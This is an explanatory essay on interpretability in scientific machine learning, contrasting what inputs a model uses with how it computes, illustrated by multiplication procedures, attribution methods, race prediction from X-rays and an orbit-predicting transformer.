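# What a scientific machine-learning model uses and how it uses it

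## What is the difference between what a model uses and how it uses it?

Scientific machine learning is the use of models trained on data to predict or study natural phenomena. Physicists train these models to identify which particle started a spray of debris in a collider, meteorologists to forecast the weather, and biologists to predict a protein's folded shape. Most of the models are neural networks, and scientists can rely on a network's predictions without knowing how it calculates them. They can often find out which measurements the network uses, but working out how it uses them is a separate and usually harder task.

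### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It consists of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, which the next layer takes as its input. Without the nonlinear functions, each output of the network would be only a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

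The weights start out random, and training sets their final values. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. People choose the layout of the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but not the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

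Many current scientific networks are transformers. A transformer takes in a collection of items, such as the particles in a collision or the amino acids in a protein, and keeps a running vector for each item, which every layer adds to. Attention heads carry information between items. For each item, a head computes a weight for each of the others and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the item's running vector. Other layers, of the ordinary kind described above, work on each item separately. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to recognise jets (narrow sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. It has 16 attention heads, a running vector of 128 numbers per particle, and about 1.3 million trainable numbers.

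### Four questions about one model

Someone who wants to understand a jet classifier of this sort could be asking any of four things.

1. Which inputs matter? The score might hang on a handful of energetic particles and hardly move when the faint ones disappear.
2. What relation between inputs and output did the network learn? The score might rise with some ratio of energies and level off past a certain value.
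3. By what internal steps does the network compute the score?
4. How does nature produce such jets? A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, the W boson decays into two lighter quarks, and the three quarks give rise to the spray.

A functional explanation describes which inputs matter to a model or what relation it has learned between those inputs and its output. A mechanistic explanation describes the model's internal steps and intermediate quantities. The phenomenon being modeled has its own mechanism, such as the decay of the top quark, which does not depend on any trained network.

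The terms follow a review of the physics literature by Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025). *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* calls an interpretation functional when it concerns the whole function from input to output, and mechanistic when it concerns how the mathematical operations inside the algorithm express a solution. It also distinguishes interpreting an algorithm from understanding the phenomenon, and local interpretations, which concern a single data point, from global ones, which concern what matters in general. The local/global division is independent of the others. For example, which particles mattered for a particular jet is a local question and which kinds of particle matter for jets in general is a global one, but both are about what the model uses.

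Functional explanations can be very detailed. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a paper on a type of network designed to be readable, ranks scientific explanations from coarse to fine. A coarse explanation is that y depends only on x₁ and x₂. A finer one is that the two contribute independently, as a sum. The finest is a formula, such as a sine of x₁ plus an exponential of x₂. Even the formula describes the function and not necessarily how the network computes it, because many procedures can compute the same function.

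Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, adopt the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. By this definition, explaining a network mechanistically means naming its parts (units, heads, or patterns spread over many units), saying what each one does, and showing how they work together to produce the output. Input-importance scores do none of this; they show, in Rai and Ganguly's words, "which inputs matter, but not how the network combines them". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the mechanistic task further into finding the properties that the network's internal vectors represent and finding the operations it performs on them.

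Claims about what a model uses need different evidence from claims about how the model uses it, because showing that a network depends on some quantity does not show where or how the network computes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) nevertheless calls the dichotomy between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best, because studying behaviour identifies what a mechanism has to explain and describes it in detail. This is a fair point about how research should proceed. Anyone looking for the steps by which a network recognises top quarks first needs to know which jets it classifies correctly.

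The mechanism of the phenomenon must be distinguished most carefully from the rest, because a model that predicts well is easily mistaken for a theory. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the old example of Ptolemy, whose Earth-centred model predicted the motions of the planets without explaining their physical causes. Anyone who learned the model's geometry of circles moving on circles could do the calculation by hand, so astronomers had a complete mechanistic explanation of the model but did not know what moves a planet.

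A model may use representations or computations that differ from those that generated its training data, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. *KAN 2.0* conjectures that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, must have uncovered important unknown physics to be so accurate. That may be true, but AlphaFold's accuracy alone doesn't establish it. A mechanism that researchers find inside a network is therefore initially a source of hypotheses about the world, and those hypotheses need tests that don't rely on the network.

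### Marr's levels of analysis

The distinction between what and how is older than deep learning. The vision scientist Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explained it with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level of explanation covers what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the total is the same whatever order the goods are in and whether or not they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these rules define addition. The next level covers how the register adds, which includes how it represents numbers and what algorithm it applies to them. For example, it might use Arabic digits and add them from the right, carrying as children learn to do at school. The lowest level covers the physical parts, such as wires or cogs. The same algorithm can be carried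 out by different physical means, so a child adding with a pencil may follow the same one as the register.

Functional explanation corresponds roughly to the "what" in Marr's top level, and mechanistic explanation to his level of representation and algorithm. The match is loose at both levels. Marr's top level also includes why the operation suits the task, which a functional explanation of a trained network does not provide. Explaining why a certain ratio of energies is a good sign of a top quark, for example, requires talking about top quarks. At the lower level, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. One can describe a cash register's method of carrying separately from its wiring, but a network has only its weights to point to. Davies and Khakzar conclude that, without further interpretation,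 one can only label the internal vectors "the representation" and the entire run of the network "the algorithm". Those labels fit every network, so they give no information about any particular one.

Marr thought the top level was the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. This is a reason to do functional work early, since it is hard to recognise the steps of a calculation before knowing what the calculation is for. Marr also held that the top level does not determine the one below it, because even with a fixed representation, several algorithms can usually carry out the same process.

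### Two ways to multiply

Suppose a model takes two positive numbers, x and y, and returns their product. Here are two procedures that would do it.

The squares procedure computes the sum x+y and the difference x−y, squares both, subtracts the second square from the first, and divides by 4:

((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4 = xy

The logarithm procedure takes the natural logarithm of each number, adds the logarithms, and applies the exponential function:

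exp(ln x + ln y) = xy

For 3 and 5, the squares procedure computes 8 and −2, then 64 and 4, then 60, and finally 15. The logarithm procedure computes 1.099 and 1.609, then 2.708, and finally 15. Both formulas are exact, so they agree for every pair of positive numbers, and no number of tests on positive inputs can tell the procedures apart. Every functional explanation of one is also a functional explanation of the other. Both use x and y, give them symmetrical roles, and compute their product.

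If we set the difference x−y to 0 inside the squares procedure and leave the sum unchanged, the inputs 3 and 5 give 64/4 = 16. We can't run the same experiment on the logarithm procedure, because no step of it computes x−y. We can instead set one of its own intermediate quantities, ln x, to 0. The answer is then 5, which one would not expect from the squares procedure.

The two procedures also differ when a number is negative. For −3 and 5, the squares procedure gives (4 − 64)/4 = −15, which is correct. The logarithm procedure gives no answer, because −3 has no real logarithm.

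Testing a wider range of inputs does not always expose the difference. *KAN 2.0* gives a repaired version of the logarithm procedure, which adds a large constant c to both numbers and subtracts the surplus at the end: exp(ln(x+c) + ln(y+c)) − c(x+y) − c². With c = 10, the inputs −3 and 5 give 105 − 20 − 100 = −15, which is correct. The procedure now fails when an input is −10 or lower, and a larger c would lower that limit further.

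Trained networks can multiply and divide using different procedures. The evidence comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection and combine the results only by adding, so a person can sometimes read the procedure off the curves. In *KAN* (2024), which introduced the design, a network trained to multiply used the identity 2xy = (x+y)² − (x²+y²). A network trained on the same task in *KAN 2.0* used ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, which the paper calls "far from obvious" from the diagram. In *KAN*, a network trained to divide positive numbers used logarithms, computing exp(ln x − ln y). These are toy problems in an architecture that is unusually easy to interpret, but they show that training can produce procedures based on either squares or logarithms.

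Engineers have deliberately designed network components that multiply by adding logarithms. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) analyses an earlier component of this kind, which first discards the sign of each input to avoid undefined values. As a result, it works only for positive inputs. Given −3 and 5, it returns roughly +15 instead of −15, and nothing in the output indicates the error.

Knowing a scientific model's internal steps matters in practice because scientists want predictions for cases they have not yet seen, such as a protein unlike any in the training set. A relation established on the available data could continue in many ways beyond those data, and it does not show which one the network will follow. Anyone who wants to alter the network also needs to know its internal steps, since altering an intermediate quantity requires knowing that the network computes it. Failures can also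 be evidence of which algorithm a system uses, because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways at the limits of their performance. Marr and Poggio concluded, mainly from evidence about human perception, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images of the two eyes.

### Access to every weight

The owner of a network can print out every number in it and still not see the steps it uses. A very small network shows why.

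This network has two inputs, x and y, four hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies the SiLU function, z/(1+e⁻ᶻ). The units' weights for x and y are (0.01, 0.01), (−0.01, −0.01), (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01). The output is 5,000 times the sum of the first two activations minus 5,000 times the sum of the last two. These twelve weights and the SiLU function define the whole network, so anyone with a calculator can work out its output for any input. But few people would see from the weights that it approximately multiplies x and y. For 3 and 5, it returns about 14.99.

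When z is small, SiLU(z) + SiLU(−z) is very close to z²/2. The network uses this to carry out the squares procedure. The first pair of units computes a scaled-down square of x+y, the second pair computes a scaled-down square of x−y, and the output subtracts the second from the first and restores the scale. *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) proves that four units of this kind can approximate multiplication as closely as desired, for inputs of either sign, within any bound fixed in advance. The proof gives no guarantee outside the bound. Given 1,000 and 1,000, the network above returns about 100,000 instead of a million, because z is no longer small and the curve no longer resembles a square.

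Setting the last two activations to zero changes the answer for 3 and 5 from about 15 to about 16. This proves that the two units matter, but not what they do. Hu and colleagues stress this difference between causal relevance and causal role, because the same effect may fit several explanations of what a component does. They propose stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. If the last two units supply the square of the difference, removing them should raise the answer by (x−y)²/4, which is 16 for the inputs 2 and 10 and 0 for 4 and 4. The network's answers change as predicted.

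A patient reader can find all this by inspecting twelve weights, but Rai and Ganguly's small jet classifier has a hundred thousand times as many. A complete record of its arithmetic for any given jet is always available, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But it is typically a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of interpretation to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, in which every instruction remains but the names and comments explaining their purpose are gone. Marr made a similar point about a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by its temperature and pressure rather than with an equation for each particle.

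According to Sharkey and colleagues, we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The explanation of the four-unit network in terms of squares meets this standard, because it lets us predict the answer for −3 and 5, the effect of removing two units, and the failure at 1,000. The list of weights alone gives the same results, but only one calculation at a time, and it doesn't show where to look for the failure.

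## How do researchers find out what a model uses?

Most methods for finding out what a model uses rely on running it on new inputs, which anyone with a copy can do even when nobody can follow the arithmetic inside it. Researchers change an input, or the training data, and measure how the output or the accuracy changes.

The AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is a standard measure of accuracy for a model that sorts cases into two classes. It equals the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a top-quark jet, than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

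### Removing inputs, retraining and gradients

In the simplest test, researchers change only one input and run the same network again. A network needs a number in every position, so they "remove" an input by replacing it with another value, such as zero, the average or a value from another case. Permutation importance applies this test to a whole dataset by shuffling one variable's values among the cases and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

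Researchers can also train a new network without the variable. If the new network does as well as the old one, the task doesn't require that variable. The old network may still have used it, because the new network can learn to use a substitute during retraining.

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. For the product xy at x = 3 and y = 5, the slope is 5 for x and 3 for y. Software can compute the slopes for all the inputs in one pass. For an image, researchers often display them as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the steepest slopes. But a slope describes only very small changes. If a jet classifier's score has levelled off at high energies, its slope there is nearly zero, even though a large drop in energy would change the score a lot.

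### Shapley values

When inputs interact, the effects of removing them one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. The earlier product of x = 3 and y = 5 shows this, with 1 as the replacement value for each input. Resetting only x lowers the output from 15 to 5, a loss of 10, and resetting only y lowers it from 15 to 3, a loss of 12. These losses add up to 22, but resetting both inputs lowers the output by 14.

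Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this double counting. To compute them, researchers start from the baseline (1, 1), where the product is 1, and switch the inputs to their real values one at a time. An input's contribution is the change in the output when that input is switched, and its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders.

| Order | Contribution of x | Contribution of y |
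|---|---|---|
| x first | 3 − 1 = 2 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| y first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Average | 6 | 8 |

The scores add up to 14, which is 15 − 1. An attribution method is called complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* describes the same idea in terms of measurements that arrive in sequence, each updating the prediction by an amount that depends on the earlier ones. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. It usually takes its baseline from a collection of data instead of a single case. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so programs often have to approximate the average.

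Integrated Gradients, another complete method, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines an input's score as the distance the input moves multiplied by the average slope along the line. From (1, 1) to (3, 5), x moves by 2 and its average slope is 3, while y moves by 4 and its average slope is 2. The scores are again 6 and 8, though the two methods do not always agree.

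The squares procedure and the logarithm procedure for multiplying therefore receive identical scores. The Shapley calculation uses only the outputs 1, 3, 5 and 15, which both procedures give, and Integrated Gradients uses only the function's slopes, which are also the same for both.

### Data planing

Attribution scores apply to the inputs as the network receives them. A physicist may instead want to know whether the network uses a quantity calculated from those inputs, such as a particle's mass. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) tested for such quantities in *What is the Machine Learning?* with a method they called data planing, after the woodworker's tool for smoothing a surface.

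Planing makes a chosen variable useless for telling two classes apart. For each class, the researcher draws up a histogram of the variable and weights each event by the inverse of its bin's height. If a bin holds 1,000 signal events and 100 background events, each signal event gets a weight of 1/1,000 and each background event 1/100, so both classes have the same total weight in that bin. Both classes are then spread evenly over the variable. The researcher trains a new network on the weighted data. The fall in AUC measures how much the variable helped to separate the classes, and an AUC near 0.5 means no usable information is left.

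Chang and colleagues trained a linear network and a deep network at each stage. The linear network had no hidden layer, so its score depended on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 units each. When the deep network does better, the classes differ in some way that a weighted sum can't capture.

The toy data had three coordinates, x, y and z. The background was uniform. The signal was denser inside a circle in the x–y plane, and its density also changed steadily with z. In the physics example, the signal was a Z′ boson, a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into an electron and a positron, and the background was electron–positron pairs from ordinary photons. The networks received the energies and momenta of the electron and positron from simulated proton collisions. The Z′ had a mass of 1 TeV and came in two versions. One interacted equally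 with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does, and the other interacted only with left-handed ones.

| Data | AUC, linear network | AUC, deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Toy: x, y, z | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| Toy: with the radius r as an extra input | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Toy: r planed | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Toy: r and z planed | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Photon-like Z′: energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 |
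| Photon-like Z′: with mass as an extra input | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Photon-like Z′: mass planed | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Left-handed Z′: energies and momenta | 0.763 | not given |
| Left-handed Z′: with mass as an extra input | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| Left-handed Z′: mass planed | 0.627 | not given |
| Left-handed Z′: mass and rapidity difference planed | 0.524 | 0.532 |

In the toy example, planing the radius removes the deep network's advantage, so the remaining information must be linear. That information is the dependence on z, and planing z as well reduces both networks to guessing.

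The mass in the physics example is the invariant mass of the pair, calculated from its total energy and momentum. Giving it to the linear network raises the AUC to 0.939, still well short of the deep network's 0.989. The linear network falls short because it can only treat a higher mass as better or worse evidence for a Z′, whereas the Z′ events cluster around 1 TeV with background on both sides. Once planing removes the mass information, neither network can separate the classes, which shows that the deep network hasn't found anything besides mass that distinguishes them.

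For the left-handed Z′, some information remains after mass is planed. Chang and colleagues suspected that it came from the difference in rapidity, a measure of how closely a particle's path follows the beam, between the electron and the positron. The electron's rapidity was usually larger in magnitude. The linear network's response had a correlation of 0.90 with the rapidity difference, and planing both variables brought the AUCs close to 0.5. The small remaining deviation could be physics or noise from the histograms.

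This is a strong functional result, but it assumes, as Chang and colleagues state, that a deep enough network with ample training uses all the information available. Planing directly shows what information the data contain, but it shows what the original network used only if that assumption holds. It also can't distinguish mass from the square of mass, since removing either removes both. A physicist also has to think of a variable before planing can test it. Chang and colleagues point out that a network can learn a circular boundary without giving anyone a way to discover that the boundary is a circle.

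### Correlated inputs, baselines and suppressors

Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading. One model uses the first thermometer, another uses the second, and a third uses their average. All three models make the same predictions, but when the temperature is 10 degrees above the baseline, the Shapley values for the two thermometers are 10 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 10 for the second, and 5 and 5 for the third. Each pair of values is correct for its own model. Retraining without the first thermometer doesn't reduce accuracy, whichever model one started with. Changing only one thermometer's reading does distinguish the models, but it gives them a combination of readings that never occurs.

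Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. When inputs are correlated in this way, retraining can yield equally good models in which their order of importance is reversed. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, unless it leaves some pairs unranked. Attributions were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between interchangeable inputs. This makes sense for studying the data, but is less helpful for explaining the one network that a laboratory actually runs.

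Scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the product of 3 and 5 is (5, 1) instead of (1, 1), the Shapley values change from 6 and 8 to −6 and 16. The score for x is now negative because 3 is below its baseline of 5, although raising x would still raise the product. With Integrated Gradients and an all-black baseline image, black pixels always score zero, even if the network relies on them being black.

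Suppressor variables are inputs that help a model although they carry no information about the target on their own. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the signal is either −1 or 1, x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. These inputs could come from two detectors, one that records the signal plus background radiation and one that records only the background. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, although a model with only x₂ could do no better than an AUC of 0.5.

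The gradient gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁. Permutation importance is also high, because shuffling x₂ ruins the subtraction. The model does use x₂, so any account of what it uses must include it. Wilming and colleagues nevertheless count the high scores as errors, since on their definition an input is important only if it has a statistical association with the target. An older method by Haufe and colleagues, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, gives x₂ zero. It is a mistake, though, to read x₂'s high scores as facts about nature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that intervening on a suppressor in the real world will change the model's prediction without changing the target.

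### Impossibility results for attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit on what someone can infer from an input's score alone about how the model behaves when that input changes a little, for example whether the output rises or falls. The limit applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

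Two models with one input each show why this can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 10. The first model's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 5. The second's also starts at 0, but climbs to 8 at an input of 7, then falls, passing through 5 at an input of 10. Completeness requires both scores to be 5 − 0 = 5, yet raising the input above 10 raises the first output and lowers the second. Neural networks are flexible enough to include such a pair for any two local behaviours. In the worst case, no rule for reading the scores beats guessing, because its rates of correctly detecting a behaviour and correctly ruling it out can't add up to more than 1.

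Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case may not be typical, because real data and training might favour better-behaved models. They therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

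Researchers can state the question precisely and run the model many times. For example, to find out whether raising x raises the output, they can raise x and check whether the output rises. This approach is hard to dispute when the question concerns one input and the model takes little compute to run, but it doesn't compactly summarize thousands of inputs at once.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a different criticism, proving that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant inputs and zero for relevant ones. It calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the prediction. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two sensors fires, and only the first has fired. The first sensor's reading is enough to fix the outcome, so the second is irrelevant. If all four combinations of readings are equally likely in the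 baseline, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the first sensor and −1/8 for the second. One could defend the −1/8, because learning that the second sensor is silent makes an alarm less likely when the first sensor's reading is unknown, so the dispute is partly about what importance should mean.

Some researchers have responded by repairing the method. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) redefines the scores to avoid all the known unsatisfactory cases, while adding little computing time. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues are more doubtful because they think repairs bring further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. None of these repairs removes the obstacle that Bilodeau and colleagues found, which affects any complete and linear score. Scientists also seldom ask how to share out a difference from a baseline, which is the question that Shapley values still answer exactly.

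### Race in X-rays

In one well-studied case, researchers applied many of these tests and still could not determine what the networks used. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists do no better than chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

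The obvious proxies did not explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. The AUC fell to 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, still far above guessing. Gichoya and colleagues then altered the chest X-rays in many ways, and in some tests they trained new networks on the altered images.

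| Change to the images | Result |
|---|---|
| Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide bone density | AUC about 0.95 |
| Lowering the resolution | AUC above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels; better than chance even at 4 × 4 |
| Adding noise | AUC 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | AUC 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Keeping only coarse structure | Large loss only once the images were badly degraded |
| Keeping only fine detail | High performance even when radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray |
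| Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted | AUC at least 0.67 |
| Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid | Little change |
| Keeping only one square of the grid | In most cases almost as good as the whole image |

The researchers concluded that they could not isolate any specific image property responsible for the predictions. This resembles the case of the two thermometers, but with many more cues. If cues to race appear throughout the image, in both coarse and fine detail, removing one leaves others for the network to use.

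Later studies have found some of the cues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to the share of pixels at each level of grey. A model based on decision trees reached an AUC of 0.77 from these shares alone. Scanner settings might explain part of this, because a neural network given only the grey levels did worse than guessing in one of the tests that held both the X-ray tube's voltage and the exposure fixed. But networks given the full images had an AUC of 0.99 with or without those controls, so grey levels and scanner settings can't fully explain how the networks identify race.

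Researchers can also generate altered versions of an image and see which visible changes move the classifier's score, as *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) did. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) used this kind of method to link predictions of Black race to a smaller upper lung volume and to how clearly the skeleton stands out from soft tissue. Its expert panel warned against concluding from the skeletal finding that bone density differs by race, because confounding variables might explain such associations. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024) found the signal for race mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

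*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models tell racial groups apart by how the images were taken and not by anatomy. The evidence is indirect, because the RadDiff system uses language and vision models to describe how two sets of images differ, not what a classifier uses. Its top answer was also right only 47% of the time on a benchmark of known differences. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that predictions of race remained accurate within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment. Acquisition clearly contributes, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Lotter that identified the patient's position as a major factor. But this evidence doesn't show that anatomy plays no part.

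Sutariya and Petersen also stress that even if a network can learn to predict race, a network trained to diagnose disease may not use it. They trained a network on diagnoses, froze it and then trained a separate classifier to predict race from its internal representation of each image. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained directly on race. Cropping the images to the lungs didn't change the AUC on the original dataset. On images from another hospital, cropping lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely reduced diagnostic accuracy.

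In November 2026, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* still described race as predictable from radiology images even when the relevant properties are not apparent to people.

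## What can input-output tests reveal about the internal computation?

Tests on a model's outputs can also provide evidence about how it works. Any proposed procedure implies how the model should respond to untried inputs or a new task, and a different response counts against the proposal. But a matching response doesn't establish that the model uses that procedure, because different procedures can give the same response. For example, if a network multiplies −3 and 5 correctly, that rules out the plain logarithm procedure but fits both the squares procedure and the repaired logarithm procedure.

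A failed prediction may not rule out a candidate computation, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions that could be wrong. For example, it may assume that further training doesn't overwrite what the network had learned, or that a change to the input alters most of what the network receives. Both assumptions can be a problem with networks that predict planetary orbits and drug binding.

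### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those shapes with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict orbits relies on Newton's law when given a new task.

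Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million trainable numbers to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating each planet's last position.

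The network could reach this accuracy using Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses or a patchwork of local rules. To narrow down the possibilities, Vafa and colleagues studied how the network learns something new from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data leave the choice open. The team's inductive bias probe starts from a postulated state, the quantities that determine everything else if the proposed account is right. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe then has three steps.

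1. Make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
2. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset (this is called fine-tuning).
3. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network works from the state, inputs with the same state should get the same answer from any one copy, and inputs with different states should usually get different answers.

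The orbit test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each and compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The transformer matched the oracle poorly, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. Then they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions on five samples.

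| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas ignore distance altogether. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

According to the appendix of Vafa and colleagues' paper, the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from a single test set, and one fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function, made all the predictions. Five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula describes this function well. They don't show that the network switches between five laws, so Vafa and colleagues read too much into them when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for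 each sample. The result against Newton's law still holds, since the search could find that law when it was present.

The masses complicate the comparison because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so even someone who knew Newton's law couldn't work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the force at two moments of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got another wrong formula, m₁/exp(r). Still, the oracle was given the masses, while the transformer had to recover them from two examples per orbit, so missing information may explain some of the gap.

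If a network fails the probe for one state, researchers can propose another and test that. Vafa and colleagues did so for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, yet did poorly on the probe when the state was the full board. They suspected that it tracked only enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. If so, it should confuse two different boards more often when both allow the same moves, and it did. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, where 1 is perfect. This supports their suggestion, but the probe can test only the states that researchers think of. The network had still learned something about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the earlier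 training.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to particular training choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins. Each bin started with its own random vector, so the vectors initially carried no information about which bins were adjacent, and training only partly added it. A weighted sum of the numbers in each bin's vector recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represented positions this imprecisely would struggle to compute a force that depends on distance, unless it also stored them more accurately in some less direct form.

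Giving the network plain coordinates removes the need to learn a map, but it also made long forecasts unstable, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With well-chosen settings, the coordinate version beat the binned version at every amount of training data they tried.

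The change that mattered most for forces was the number of past positions the network could see. With a short enough time step, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two. A network that sees a long stretch of the path could instead fit an ellipse to it and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity with linear probes, which try to predict a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. (The inductive bias probe, despite its name, never looks at activations.)

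| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that saw more of the path also made more accurate forecasts, so anyone choosing a network by its accuracy would have chosen one that used ellipses.

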